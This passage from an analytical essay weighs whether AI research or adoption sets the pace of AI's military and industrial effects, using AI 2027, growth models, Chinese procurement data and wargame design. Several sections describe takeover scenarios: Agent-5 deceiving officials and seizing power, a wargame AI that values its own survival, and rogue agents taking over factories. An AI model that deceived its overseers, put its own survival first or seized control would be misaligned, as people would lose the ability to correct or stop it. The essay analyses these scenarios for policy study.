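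Developers can also pause voluntarily. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and rebuilds its research around safer models, which delays superintelligence by four months. OpenBrain loses its lead because DeepCent keeps going. The same pause would barely affect an adoption-driven scenario, where the ministry is years away from using the model it has already chosen.

| Friction, or way round it | Duration | Account that tends to omit it | Effect of restoring it |
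|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Median of 3.5 years for a full federal review, according to the Council on Environmental Quality | Research-driven | New factories open up to 3.5 years later |
| Factory construction | 1 to 3 years, or 10 months at the extreme, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse | Research-driven | Mass production of robots starts 1 to 3 years later |
| Physical experiments | Possibly a few years before extra research effort yields new technology, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse | Research-driven | New weapons and medicines arrive a few years later |
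| Security approval | Months or years, according to the Pentagon's Katie Arrington | Research-driven | Wide military use starts months or years later |
| Political consent | No usual duration | Research-driven | Anything from no change to superintelligence in 2040 |
| Pause by a developer | Four months in *AI 2027* | Both | That developer's later models slip by about the same amount |
| Internal deployment | No wait for a customer | Adoption-driven | AI research speeds up before adoption is wide |
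| Cyber operations | Little wait for hardware, but access can take years | Adoption-driven | Some military effects come before normal procurement ends |
| AI that does its own integration | Unknown | Adoption-driven | Installation and training take less time |
| Emergency powers | About a month in *AI 2027* | Adoption-driven | Up to two years of budgeting disappear |

### *AI 2027* with the delays put back

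Suppose research goes as it does in the race ending, but the rest of the government and the economy move more slowly. Security approval and testing add a year before the armed forces can use Agent-5 widely. A frightened government waives many permits, so the remaining ones take one year, and the factories then take two years to build. New weapons need another year of field trials. These figures are illustrative, but they are near the middle or the fast end of the ranges in the table.

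| Event | Race ending | With delays |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all the coding in AI research | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| Senior officials consult it | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| Wide military use | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
| Large numbers of new weapons | 2029 | 2033 |
| AI kills almost everyone and takes over | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |

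The dates of the research milestones don't change, because none of them needs a new factory or a government purchase. The theft of Agent-2 stays in February 2027 and the decision about Agent-4 in October. Senior officials can still consult Agent-5 in December if a few secure machines are ready. The date of the takeover does change, because the AI needs robots to keep its power stations and data centres running once people are gone.

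The gap between superintelligence and a large robot industry therefore grows from one year to four. People could use that time to discover that Agent-5 is deceiving them and switch it off, but only if those in charge remain willing to question its advice. In the race ending, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials within a few months, which requires no factories.

Slow construction also reduces the value of a small lead in research. In November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain. If an American robot factory takes 24 months to build and a Chinese one takes 10, China starts three months later but opens its first factory 11 months earlier. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win industrial dominance this way. Faster construction would not overcome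 an American research lead that had grown to several years.

Uncertainty about the pace of research is at least as large as these delays. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, a year of events would take five years, postponing superintelligence by four years. Any delay from permits would be added to that.

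### The ministry without its procurement delay

In the opening example of slow adoption, the ministry had to wait for its 2030 budget to pay for a model finished in January 2028. Its logistics officers got the system in 2032, and the army reorganised in 2035, four years after its rival.

Suppose emergency powers let the ministry buy the model as soon as it appears. Without the two-year wait for money, officers get the system in 2030. Whether the army also reorganises sooner depends on why it took until 2035. If officers needed three years of practice with the system, the army reorganises in 2033 and the rival's advantage shrinks from four years to two. In the story, however, the army reorganised after a new chief of staff had abolished two layers of headquarters. If that general still takes office at the same time, the army still reorganises in 2035, and officers spend the five years before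 then using the system to write the same reports as before.

Faster procurement would help cyber units more, because a unit with approved computers and access to enemy networks could use the model in 2028 without waiting for anyone to reorganise the supply system. It would not change the date of the laboratory's breakthrough. It would change the later levelling-off of research, which in the scenario results from scarce chips and slow training runs, only if the ministry's money paid for more chips.

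### Does superintelligence remove friction or only meet it sooner?

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI becomes so important in *AI 2027* that everything else "gets steamrolled" by it. Alexander explains that the team expects this because AI in the scenario improves inside a data centre until it is superintelligent, and only then has to deal with a world that has otherwise barely changed. It meets the same obstacles as a weaker system would, but is far more able to overcome them. Sceptics, he says, usually imagine slightly better AI automating a little more of the economy, which then helps to build slightly better AI, with every round having to wait for factories and regulators.

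MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more careful case. They think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even without a software-driven explosion. Their model is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where the left side is the growth rate of technology, $A$ is its current level, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. They set $\lambda$ at 0.75, so doubling research effort makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They set $\beta$ at 2.4, which makes each further advance harder to find. Progress at ten times the normal pace for a decade then requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year once it has caught up with that of human researchers, which comes to almost ten-million-fold in a decade.

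Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace $S$ with $C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$, where $C$ is thinking and $P$ is everything physical. If $P$ stays fixed, making progress ten times faster takes an extra 3.7 times as much thinking at the start. They round up generously and assume that a century of progress in a decade would need 10,000 times as much thinking in total, which still leaves a thousandfold margin.

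The margin depends on the form of the equation, which allows enough thinking to make up for any shortage of physical work. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, a fixed $P$ limits effective research effort to

$$\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 3.3$$

times its starting level. Progress could then never go more than about 2.5 times as fast as at the start, however many AI researchers there were. MacAskill and Moorhouse test a different pessimistic assumption in a footnote, in which extra researchers become less and less useful because experiments have to happen in sequence. Ten million times the research effort then raises technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. That is above the 15 per cent they need, but they concede that their case "no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding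 ideas.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the amount of physical work would not stay fixed. Society could move people into running experiments and later use robots. AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most informative experiments to run. This argument is persuasive for materials science or robot design but weaker for drug trials, which they list among the things that are hard to speed up. They add that slow progress in medicine need not hold back the average across all fields, but that average doesn't help a military that needs one particular weapon.

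In the industrial stage, which follows the technology, AI and robots build the factories that make more robots. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and devote three quarters of their capacity to it. The number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. They think growth could eventually become much faster, and note that fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week.

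AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues from prices that industrial growth would be fast. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That ignores electricity, repairs and the hours when the robot has no work. More importantly, the payback period indicates how much investors would want more robots, not how fast anyone could build them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that construction would set the pace at first.

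They doubt that permits would hold for long, arguing that any country that waived them and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. At their doubling time of two and a half years, a country that started with a tenth of the world's industry would take about eight years to match everyone else combined, even if the others stood still. A government might give in much earlier out of fear, but the economic pressure alone would take several elections to become overwhelming.

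MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly fear that technology will move too fast for the people who have to make decisions about it. They compare rapid technological change to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, partly because the law requires 15 days' notice. If technology moved ten times as fast, a one-month delay would span ten months of progress at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that superintelligence would sweep every institution aside, and they want governments to reform slow procedures before an intelligence explosion begins.

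Superintelligence might cut construction times to the Shanghai factory's ten months or less. But nobody would be obliged to approve a plan just because it was better, which is the obstacle Narayanan and Kapoor stress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors rely on persuasion to overcome it, and maintain that the race ending would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Typical lobbyists often fail, however, and in the scenario OpenBrain's net approval rating is minus 35 per cent in July 2027.

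## Whether military-civil fusion makes China faster at adopting AI

Some security analysts think the Chinese state can move AI from firms into its armed forces and industry faster than the United States can. They believe it can waive permits at will and give its army whatever Chinese companies invent, which would let it avoid many of the delays that slow other countries.

Most of them point to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and resources between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Farrow argues in *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* that the policy lets Beijing turn technology investment into military applications quickly and efficiently. Lee (2025) writes in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* that it has already sped up the modernisation of the PLA, China's armed forces. But examples of Chinese progress can't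 show that China adopts AI faster than the United States without comparable American figures. The claim also covers both armies and factories, and a country could adopt AI quickly in one and slowly in the other.

### How the policy works

Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Later leaders also wanted civilian companies to supply the army. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. According to *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, the Communist Party set up a central commission for the policy in 2017, with Xi as director, and every province then created its own commission.

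State-backed funds invest in firms that make dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses. In *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report from the American defence think tank CNAS, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai counted more than 35 such funds, which together planned to raise over $68.5 billion. They cautioned that some funds don't spend all they raise, that some may claim more money than they have, and that part of the money may flow back to state-owned arms makers. Since 2015 the armed forces have also published more of their requests openly, so that companies without established military contacts can bid.

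American officials have often described the policy as compulsory. Mike Pence, then vice president, said in 2019 that companies in China must by law share their technology with the military. Kania and Laskai found no such law. The party can force a company to hand over a particular invention, but companies also stall. When a regulator asked the ride-hailing firm Didi for user data, Didi first resisted and then printed the data on paper. An army adopting AI needs a supplier's engineers to fit the software to its data and maintain it for years, and threats are a poor way to get that help.

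The term has since almost vanished from official documents. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and the outline of the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 does not contain it. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* makes a good case that Beijing hid the policy because it was provoking American sanctions. Several provincial offices still operate, and a joint naval laboratory in Qingdao merely dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) reports that listed companies have obscured the name of a state fund that invests in dual-use firms. Cheung's *Back to the Future* (2025) describes a related policy, National Strategic Integration, which he considers opaque and still in its infancy. So the policy probably survives, but the secrecy has made it harder to tell whether it speeds anything up.

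### AI Plus and the factory floor

China's main AI policy for the civilian economy is "AI Plus", which the government introduced in 2024. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a detailed plan under which the use of new AI-equipped devices and AI agents should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan doesn't specify how to measure this use. A phone with a built-in chatbot might qualify as easily as a redesigned factory, and local officials have a strong incentive to count generously.

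*The AI Race Goes Global*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call China's approach "diffusion-forward". Beijing sets targets, local governments turn them into orders, and more than 2,000 state funds supply capital. The city of Liuzhou, for instance, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry. UBTECH's plant there reportedly went from its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 to its thousandth that December. That growth in production is impressive, but it doesn't show how much useful work the robots do. Chen and Rithmire also see limits, with AI use still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai and public finances strained by overinvestment in industry.

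*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) says China may already be years ahead in putting AI to use. It cites 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and 260 hospitals that use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those hospitals are less than 1 per cent of the roughly 38,000 in China. The paper also cites a survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Trust probably makes adoption easier, especially in hospitals and schools.

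Their strongest evidence is industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 installed in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined, and about 34,000 in the United States. But Klaassen and McDonald also put China's manufacturing workforce at 105 million and America's at 13 million. China therefore installed only slightly more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States did.

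Klaassen and McDonald add that China has overtaken Germany and Japan in robots per worker, but this depends on which workforce figure is used. For 2023, the International Federation of Robotics gave China 470 robots per 10,000 factory workers and the United States 295. It counted about 1.76 million robots in China, which implies a workforce of only about 37 million. With the 105 million workers in Klaassen and McDonald's own article, China would have about 170 robots per 10,000, well below the American figure.

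Most industrial robots also repeat movements programmed in advance, so the number of robots is a poor measure of AI use. It is a better indicator of how quickly AI could spread later, because a factory that already has robots, sensors and technicians can add better software without rebuilding the production line. China has far more such factories than any other country.

### What the PLA buys

The best public data on Chinese military purchases come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They defined AI broadly, counting drones, simulators and data systems as well as language models.

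The contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. One company sold the PLA a system for analysing large amounts of data for $572,622, and another won a contract for speech processing and translation. The number of awards the PLA published rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

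At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won two or more, and found that 243 of them did not describe themselves as state-owned. These "nontraditional vendors" won 764 contracts, more than state firms or research institutions did. But state firms won $242.9 million, or about 63 per cent of the disclosed value that went to the 338 organisations, while the nontraditional vendors won $100.8 million. The average state contract was worth more than four times as much as the average nontraditional vendor's contract.

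A nontraditional vendor can also have close ties to the state. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, who had helped design fighter jets, founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments invested heavily. Tengden sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases in which a firm outside the state sector supplied a complete weapon system. The policy's designers would presumably count that sale as a success, but the expertise behind it came from the state arms industry rather than from one of the best commercial AI laboratories.

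Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, about the same share as state firms. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign of real competition, but they acknowledge that the notices list only the three most competitive bids. Most of the failures may therefore be missing, which weakens the evidence considerably. The success rate also excludes contracts that private firms had no chance to bid for, and state firms remain protected in the market for major weapons.

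A second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in the same two years. PLA units wanted software to find submarines, track satellites, produce deepfakes and help commanders make decisions. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many requests gave the supplier only three to six months to finish the work, and none was for a major weapon system.

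Some of the requests were for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. The study covers requests only up to December 2024, so parts of the PLA were seeking the company's models within two years of its founding. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models. A Chinese unit that runs one on its own computers can keep using it whatever the company later decides, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic forced American units to plan for losing Claude.

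All this is evidence of demand. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the suppliers delivered anything that worked or whether units used it, and they think many of the requests were for experiments from which the PLA expected little. Comparing the number of requests with the number of contracts doesn't give a success rate either, because one purchase can produce several notices and the PLA doesn't publish everything. A three-month deadline may mean that the PLA learns quickly from cheap trials, or just as easily that it buys many prototypes and abandons most of them, as the Pentagon often has.

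### Obstacles inside the system

Kania and Laskai argued in 2021 that Americans were treating China's military-civil fusion as an achievement when it was still an ambition. Chinese experts estimated that only 2 per cent of the country's private high-tech firms did any defence work in 2019, mainly in supporting roles. In 2010 the figure was just under 1 per cent. State-owned arms makers defended their monopolies, and private firms struggled to get licences and meet secrecy rules. Companies with foreign investors could not get the licences at all, which excluded many of China's leading technology companies. Many Chinese specialists thought the United States had the most successful military-civil fusion.

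Some of that evidence is now old, and the CSET contracts suggest that private firms have gained ground since. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion deserves the credit, because China's technology industry was growing fast anyway. Some barriers also remain. Many PLA requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes newer firms, although the requests for DeepSeek's models show that units can make exceptions. Kania later gave the policy more weight, telling a congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023) that it might have an especially large effect in new fields such as AI and robotics, where the American advantage was not assured.

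Chinese military writers often discuss the PLA's difficulties frankly. Besides the state monopolies, they worry about securing networks in wartime and about the quality of their officers. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support software partly because its leaders don't trust officers' judgement. This distrust gives the PLA a strong motive to buy AI but makes it harder to use well, because officers who aren't trusted to make decisions may not dare to overrule the software when it is wrong.

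Corruption in procurement has reached the top of the armed forces. Li Shangfu ran the PLA's equipment department from 2017 to 2022 and then became defence minister. Xi's government dismissed him in 2023, and the party expelled him the next year for bribery. In January 2026 the authorities put Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff, under investigation. By then, five of the six officers who joined the Central Military Commission's leadership in 2022 had been removed or put under investigation.

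The purges don't seem to have stopped small purchases, since AI contracts rose by a fifth in 2024. The purges could do more harm to reorganisation, which is slower and, according to Michael Horowitz's theory, requires experiments and a willingness to overrule old offices. A general who has just seen most of his superiors purged has good reasons to avoid both. In the long run, the purges might help better suppliers win contracts by reducing bribery.

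### Ding's diffusion deficit

Jeffrey Ding, whose theory of rising powers emphasises the spread of technology over its invention, thinks China is weak at spreading technology, which the fusion claim assumes it does well. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) sets out his distinction between innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce breakthroughs, and diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. A country that is much better at the first than the second has a diffusion deficit, and observers who look only at its inventions will overestimate how much it will grow.

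*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) cites as evidence the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which China ranked on average about 14th in the world for measures of innovation capacity and about 47th for measures of diffusion capacity. Ding has also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. On his theory, such universities supply the engineers that diffusion needs.

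Klaassen and McDonald cite Ding's book to support their view that deployment decides the race, but they don't mention that Ding has judged China to be the weaker side at deployment.

His figures predate ChatGPT, however, and free Chinese models may have increased adoption since then by making AI cheap for small firms, a possibility raised with him on Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion*. Personal use of generative AI in China roughly doubled in six months to 515 million people in June 2025, according to the country's official internet statistics agency. That was 36.5 per cent of the population, while half of American adults used it outside work that November. The two surveys differ in date and in the ages they cover, but they don't suggest that China leads in personal use.

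Ding (2023) testified to the Senate that his argument concerns long-term economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A country could spread AI slowly among its small businesses and still get it quickly to a few favoured military units. The diffusion deficit is therefore a serious objection to the claim that fusion speeds up AI adoption in industry, but a weak objection to the claim that it does so in the military.

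### China and the United States side by side

Very few of the available figures measure the same thing in both countries.

| Measure | China | United States | How fair is the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deliver military AI | Many requests allow 3 to 6 months | Software programmes should show a usable capability within a year of first spending money | Poor: these are deadlines, not delivery times, and cover different stages |
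| Military AI contracts | $535.5 million disclosed for 2023 and 2024 | Up to $800 million for four AI laboratories in 2025 | Poor: the Chinese figure omits secret contracts and the American one is a ceiling |
| Military users of language models | No public figure | More than a million people within about two months of GenAI.mil's launch | None possible |
| Firms that use AI | Targets of 70 and 90 per cent for devices and agents | 24.6 per cent of firms in October 2026 | None: a target is not a survey result |
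| People who use generative AI | 36.5 per cent of the population in June 2025 | 50 per cent of adults outside work in November 2025 | Rough |
| New industrial robots in 2024 | About 295,000 | About 34,000 | Good, but most robots are not AI |

The first row probably contributes most to the impression that China is faster. A Chinese deadline of three to six months starts when a contractor signs, while the two years that an American start-up may wait for money come before signing. Nobody has published the equivalent wait in China. American officials can also sign prototype agreements quickly when they want to. Researchers could make a fair comparison by following similar projects in both countries, such as software that translates intercepted speech, from the first request to regular use by a unit. The PLA's secrecy makes the Chinese half of that study nearly impossible to do from public records.

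On this evidence, China has a clear lead in the number of factories ready for automation and seems willing to try many cheap military prototypes, but nobody has shown that its armed forces put AI into regular use sooner than America's.

### What a Chinese lead in adoption would be worth

If adoption sets the pace, even a modest Chinese advantage in adoption speed could decide the contest. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by six months, but a PLA unit fields a model in six months while an American command that needs a new budget line takes 24. The PLA unit's model would then be a year more advanced than the American command's and, at the doubling rate METR measured, could handle tasks about ten times as long.

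Six months is generous to the PLA, because the deadlines in its requests don't include time for budgeting, security approval and training. The advantage also disappears where American adoption is already fast. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day deadline for adding new models to a website it has already approved, the PLA would still be five months behind even if it installed each Chinese model on the day it came out.

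If AI research sets the pace, China's advantage in adoption matters much less. If the leading American laboratory began to make progress ten times as fast as before and its Chinese rival did not, the American laboratory would make five years of progress at the old pace in six months, while the rival would make half a year's. The American lead would grow from six months to five years, and fielding models 18 months sooner would not make up for that.

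If an intelligence explosion sets the pace, Beijing would have prioritised the wrong process. Webster wrote in August 2025 that China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States, that many of China's reportedly stood unused, and that Chinese officials cared more about near-term adoption than about reaching AGI. He added that China might be pursuing AGI in secret, so its public priorities may not reflect its real ones.

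China's factories could still matter after an American breakthrough, because China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. If Chinese laboratories caught up or stole the model before American industry had expanded, China could mass-produce the new machines sooner than the United States. This would help China only if the United States had not already used its lead to cripple Chinese networks or factories.

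## How scenarios and wargames fix their own clocks

Governments and research institutes sometimes use tabletop exercises to explore contests like the one between American laboratories and Chinese factories. Participants play presidents, ministers and company heads facing a developing crisis. Before they start, a designer decides how much time each turn represents and usually how quickly AI improves. Those decisions determine much of the game's pace, so its results are poor evidence about whether research or adoption sets the pace in reality.

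### Eight turns for one purchase

Suppose each turn represents three months, and a defence ministry orders an AI system that takes two years to arrive. The purchase then takes

$$\frac{24 \text{ months}}{3 \text{ months per turn}} = 8 \text{ turns}$$

At 30 minutes a turn, that is four hours of play, not counting briefings or breaks. Even if the ministry orders the system in the first turn, the system will arrive just as the game ends. A sensible player would therefore skip the order and use the turns for summits, sanctions and cyber attacks.

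The research milestones of *AI 2027* fit easily into the same game. The scenario's simulated path from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about nine months, or three turns.

| Length of a turn | Turns for a two-year procurement | Turns from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | About 104 | About 39 |
| 3 months | 8 | 3 |
| 1 year | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 2 years | 1 | Less than 1 |

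Long turns have the opposite effect. With two-year turns, the ministry has its system by the next turn, but a whole intelligence explosion can take place between two decisions. Players can watch and intervene in a process only if it lasts longer than one turn and ends before the game does. In a game with eight three-month turns, the process must take between three months and two years.

### What the rules leave to the players

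*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes an exercise, run by that team, in which people play roles such as the American president, China and the head of a leading AI company. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an afternoon session with about a dozen players. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which turned out to put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. The pace was not left to dice. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI improved at the rate given in the *AI 2027* forecast.

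The players could still change how governments and companies responded, and so how the story ended. People can learn a lot about the politics of a rapid takeoff from such a game, but not whether one is likely. About 25 tabletop exercises also informed *AI 2027* before it was published. If later games use its timetable, citing them as support for that timetable would be circular.

RAND's Day After exercises cover much less time. In each one, 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising the president on a crisis, in two turns. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario that opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The second turn is set about a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, and the agents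 are taking over factories. The designers wrote both turns in advance, so the players' first recommendations can't prevent the second crisis.

Players in every run wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, a way to shut down particular machines and a back channel to China. Nobody can set all this up in a week, so they could only conclude that the United States should have prepared earlier. That may well be true, but players on a one-week timetable would reach the same conclusion whether governments normally took two months or ten years to adopt new equipment.

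The setting also holds adoption fixed. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, but the players assume that technology and politics have hardly changed except where the scenario specifies otherwise. The attacking AI is much more capable than today's systems, while its targets are about as vulnerable as they are now. This is a fair simplification for a power grid, but less so for cyber defences, which companies could update with new AI within weeks.

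*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of another Day After scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months and an American company then claims to have crossed the threshold. Players disagreed about how much time they had. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They saw slow institutions as an obstacle, but research set the deadline, and the exercise didn't test whether the government could move that fast.

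Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers at several universities, covers years or decades. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes early games of four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In the more structured version, technologies form a tree, and teams must master earlier ones before attempting later ones. Each team divides a limited supply of AI "talent" between research and products, and rolls one die for each unit of talent it assigns to a project.

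These rules favour invention over adoption. Each product has a card listing the technology it requires and its effect on the game. Avin and colleagues describe no further step in which an army tests the product or retrains its officers. But better AI doesn't speed up research as it does in *AI 2027*, because the number of dice depends on talent rather than on how good the AI already is. Later rules allow only two policy actions per turn, so a government has to choose which problems to deal with.

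A dated narrative has no players at all. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that version and did it again. Each chapter assumes that everything in the previous ones has happened, so even a story made of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is

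$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

The dates are also hard to change once the chapters depend on them. When *AI 2027* came out, its team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They had considered setting the story about a year later but decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of time and hardly changed the implications. That was reasonable for their main argument about the dangers of rapid progress, but a year matters a great deal to a ministry deciding whether it has time for another budget cycle.

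| Format | What the designer fixes | What participants can change | Driver the rules favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* exercise | The pace of AI progress and a few months per round | Decisions by governments, companies and the AI | AI research |
| RAND's Day After exercises | Both stages of the crisis | Advice to the president | Sudden advances in AI, with little time for adoption |
| Intelligence Rising | The order of technologies and the number of policy actions | Research priorities, policies and deals | Research by people, with government attention in short supply |
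| Dated narrative | Every event and date | Nothing, though readers can write another branch | Whichever process the writers use to date the chapters |

### Why designers do it

For their first two years, Avin and colleagues ran games with very few rules. Players chose their own roles and actions, and the results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works. These games explored many possible futures, but it was hard to find patterns across them. Fixed rules make games easier to compare. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a description by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the designers wanted decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions.

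RAND's format is short so that busy people can take part without preparing and researchers can repeat it with many groups. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in the same two-turn format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Smith and colleagues chose a near date because AI is improving quickly. They also think American policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises than through laws passed in advance. Girven describes the RAND series' goal as "not prediction but preparedness". A fixed clock is fine for that purpose, as long as nobody later uses the exercise as a forecast.

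Kokotajlo and his colleagues value concrete dates and events because vague claims are hard to check. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. This test is useful, but its result depends on how soon superintelligence arrives in the story. A programme that takes three years to train engineers will fail if superintelligence arrives in two years, but might succeed if it takes ten.

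Using role-play may also favour fast scenarios. One of the conditions Avin and colleagues list for when role-play suits a problem is that people expect large changes. If they expect small ones, they can extrapolate from the past instead. Researchers who think AI will spread gradually therefore have less reason to design a game about it, and the games that exist probably overrepresent sudden change.

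Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who role-played a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. This is a good reason to use games to study how leaders might respond to an AI crisis, but it doesn't show that games can predict how long a training run or a security approval takes.

### Slow governments or slow rules?

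Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe governments as "reactive and slow", drawing on facilitators' experience of 43 games of Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024. The rules, the players or the real world could each explain this, so it doesn't by itself show that institutions set the pace.

The limit of two policy actions per turn could by itself make governments slow. If a government faces three new problems every turn, and each requires an action, one is left over each time and six are waiting after six turns. With three actions per turn, none would be waiting.

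In the early games, players also learned the results of many actions only from the facilitator's update at the start of the next turn. If a rival made a breakthrough early in a one-year turn, a government might not respond for most of a year. A real president could order a response within days, even if the ministries took years to carry it out.

The players could also affect the pace. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president can do but knew much less about what the heads of technology companies and AI laboratories can do. Unfamiliarity with the role should therefore have slowed the company players more than the government players. They also found that the growing number of options could overwhelm players, which might make any team hesitate. People playing officials may also lack government experience. Of the 50 participants in the four runs of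 Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only the last group consisted entirely of current or former officials.

The description also fits much of what happens outside the game, such as the Pentagon's delays over requirements, budgets and security approvals. Governments probably are slow to buy and absorb AI, but the evidence for this comes from records of such delays, and the games add little.

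Designers could test how much the rules delay governments by running 40 games, half with two policy actions per turn and half with four. In each half, experienced officials would play ten games and students would play the other ten. If governments act much sooner with four actions whoever is playing, the rules caused much of the delay. If officials act sooner than students under the same rules, experience matters. Slow governments in all four groups would be a more interesting result, but a facilitator who expects governments to be slow might still narrate them that way, so someone who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment should judge the results.

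### Games that could test the driver

A designer could keep three-month turns and make the pace of research uncertain. At the start of each turn, the facilitator rolls a die. On a 1 or 2, AI doesn't improve; on a 3, 4 or 5, it advances one step; and on a 6, it advances three. The average is still one step per turn, but players can no longer plan around a known date for superintelligence.

Adoption could have its own deck of cards, with delays taken from real cases. Project Maven fielded its first algorithms in about eight months, and GPT-4 took 14 months to reach a top-secret cloud. A start-up may wait 24 months for a budget line, and Maven took about 78 months to become a formal programme. In three-month turns, these delays last 3, 5, 8 and 26 turns, rounded up. If a ministry orders a system in the first turn of an eight-turn game, the system would arrive before the end only with one of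 the two shortest delays. A serious version of the deck would need many more cases, including failures, and would separate the arrival of software from the reorganisation that makes it useful.

Designers could then test which process sets the pace by slowing each one separately and seeing which events happen later. Suppose one country gains a decisive advantage in turn six on average. If halving the speed of research delays this to turn ten, while doubling every adoption delay leaves it at turn six, then research sets the pace. The reverse result would point to adoption. Either result would still depend on what the designers and facilitators believe an army gains from better AI, so they should publish those assumptions and vary them too.

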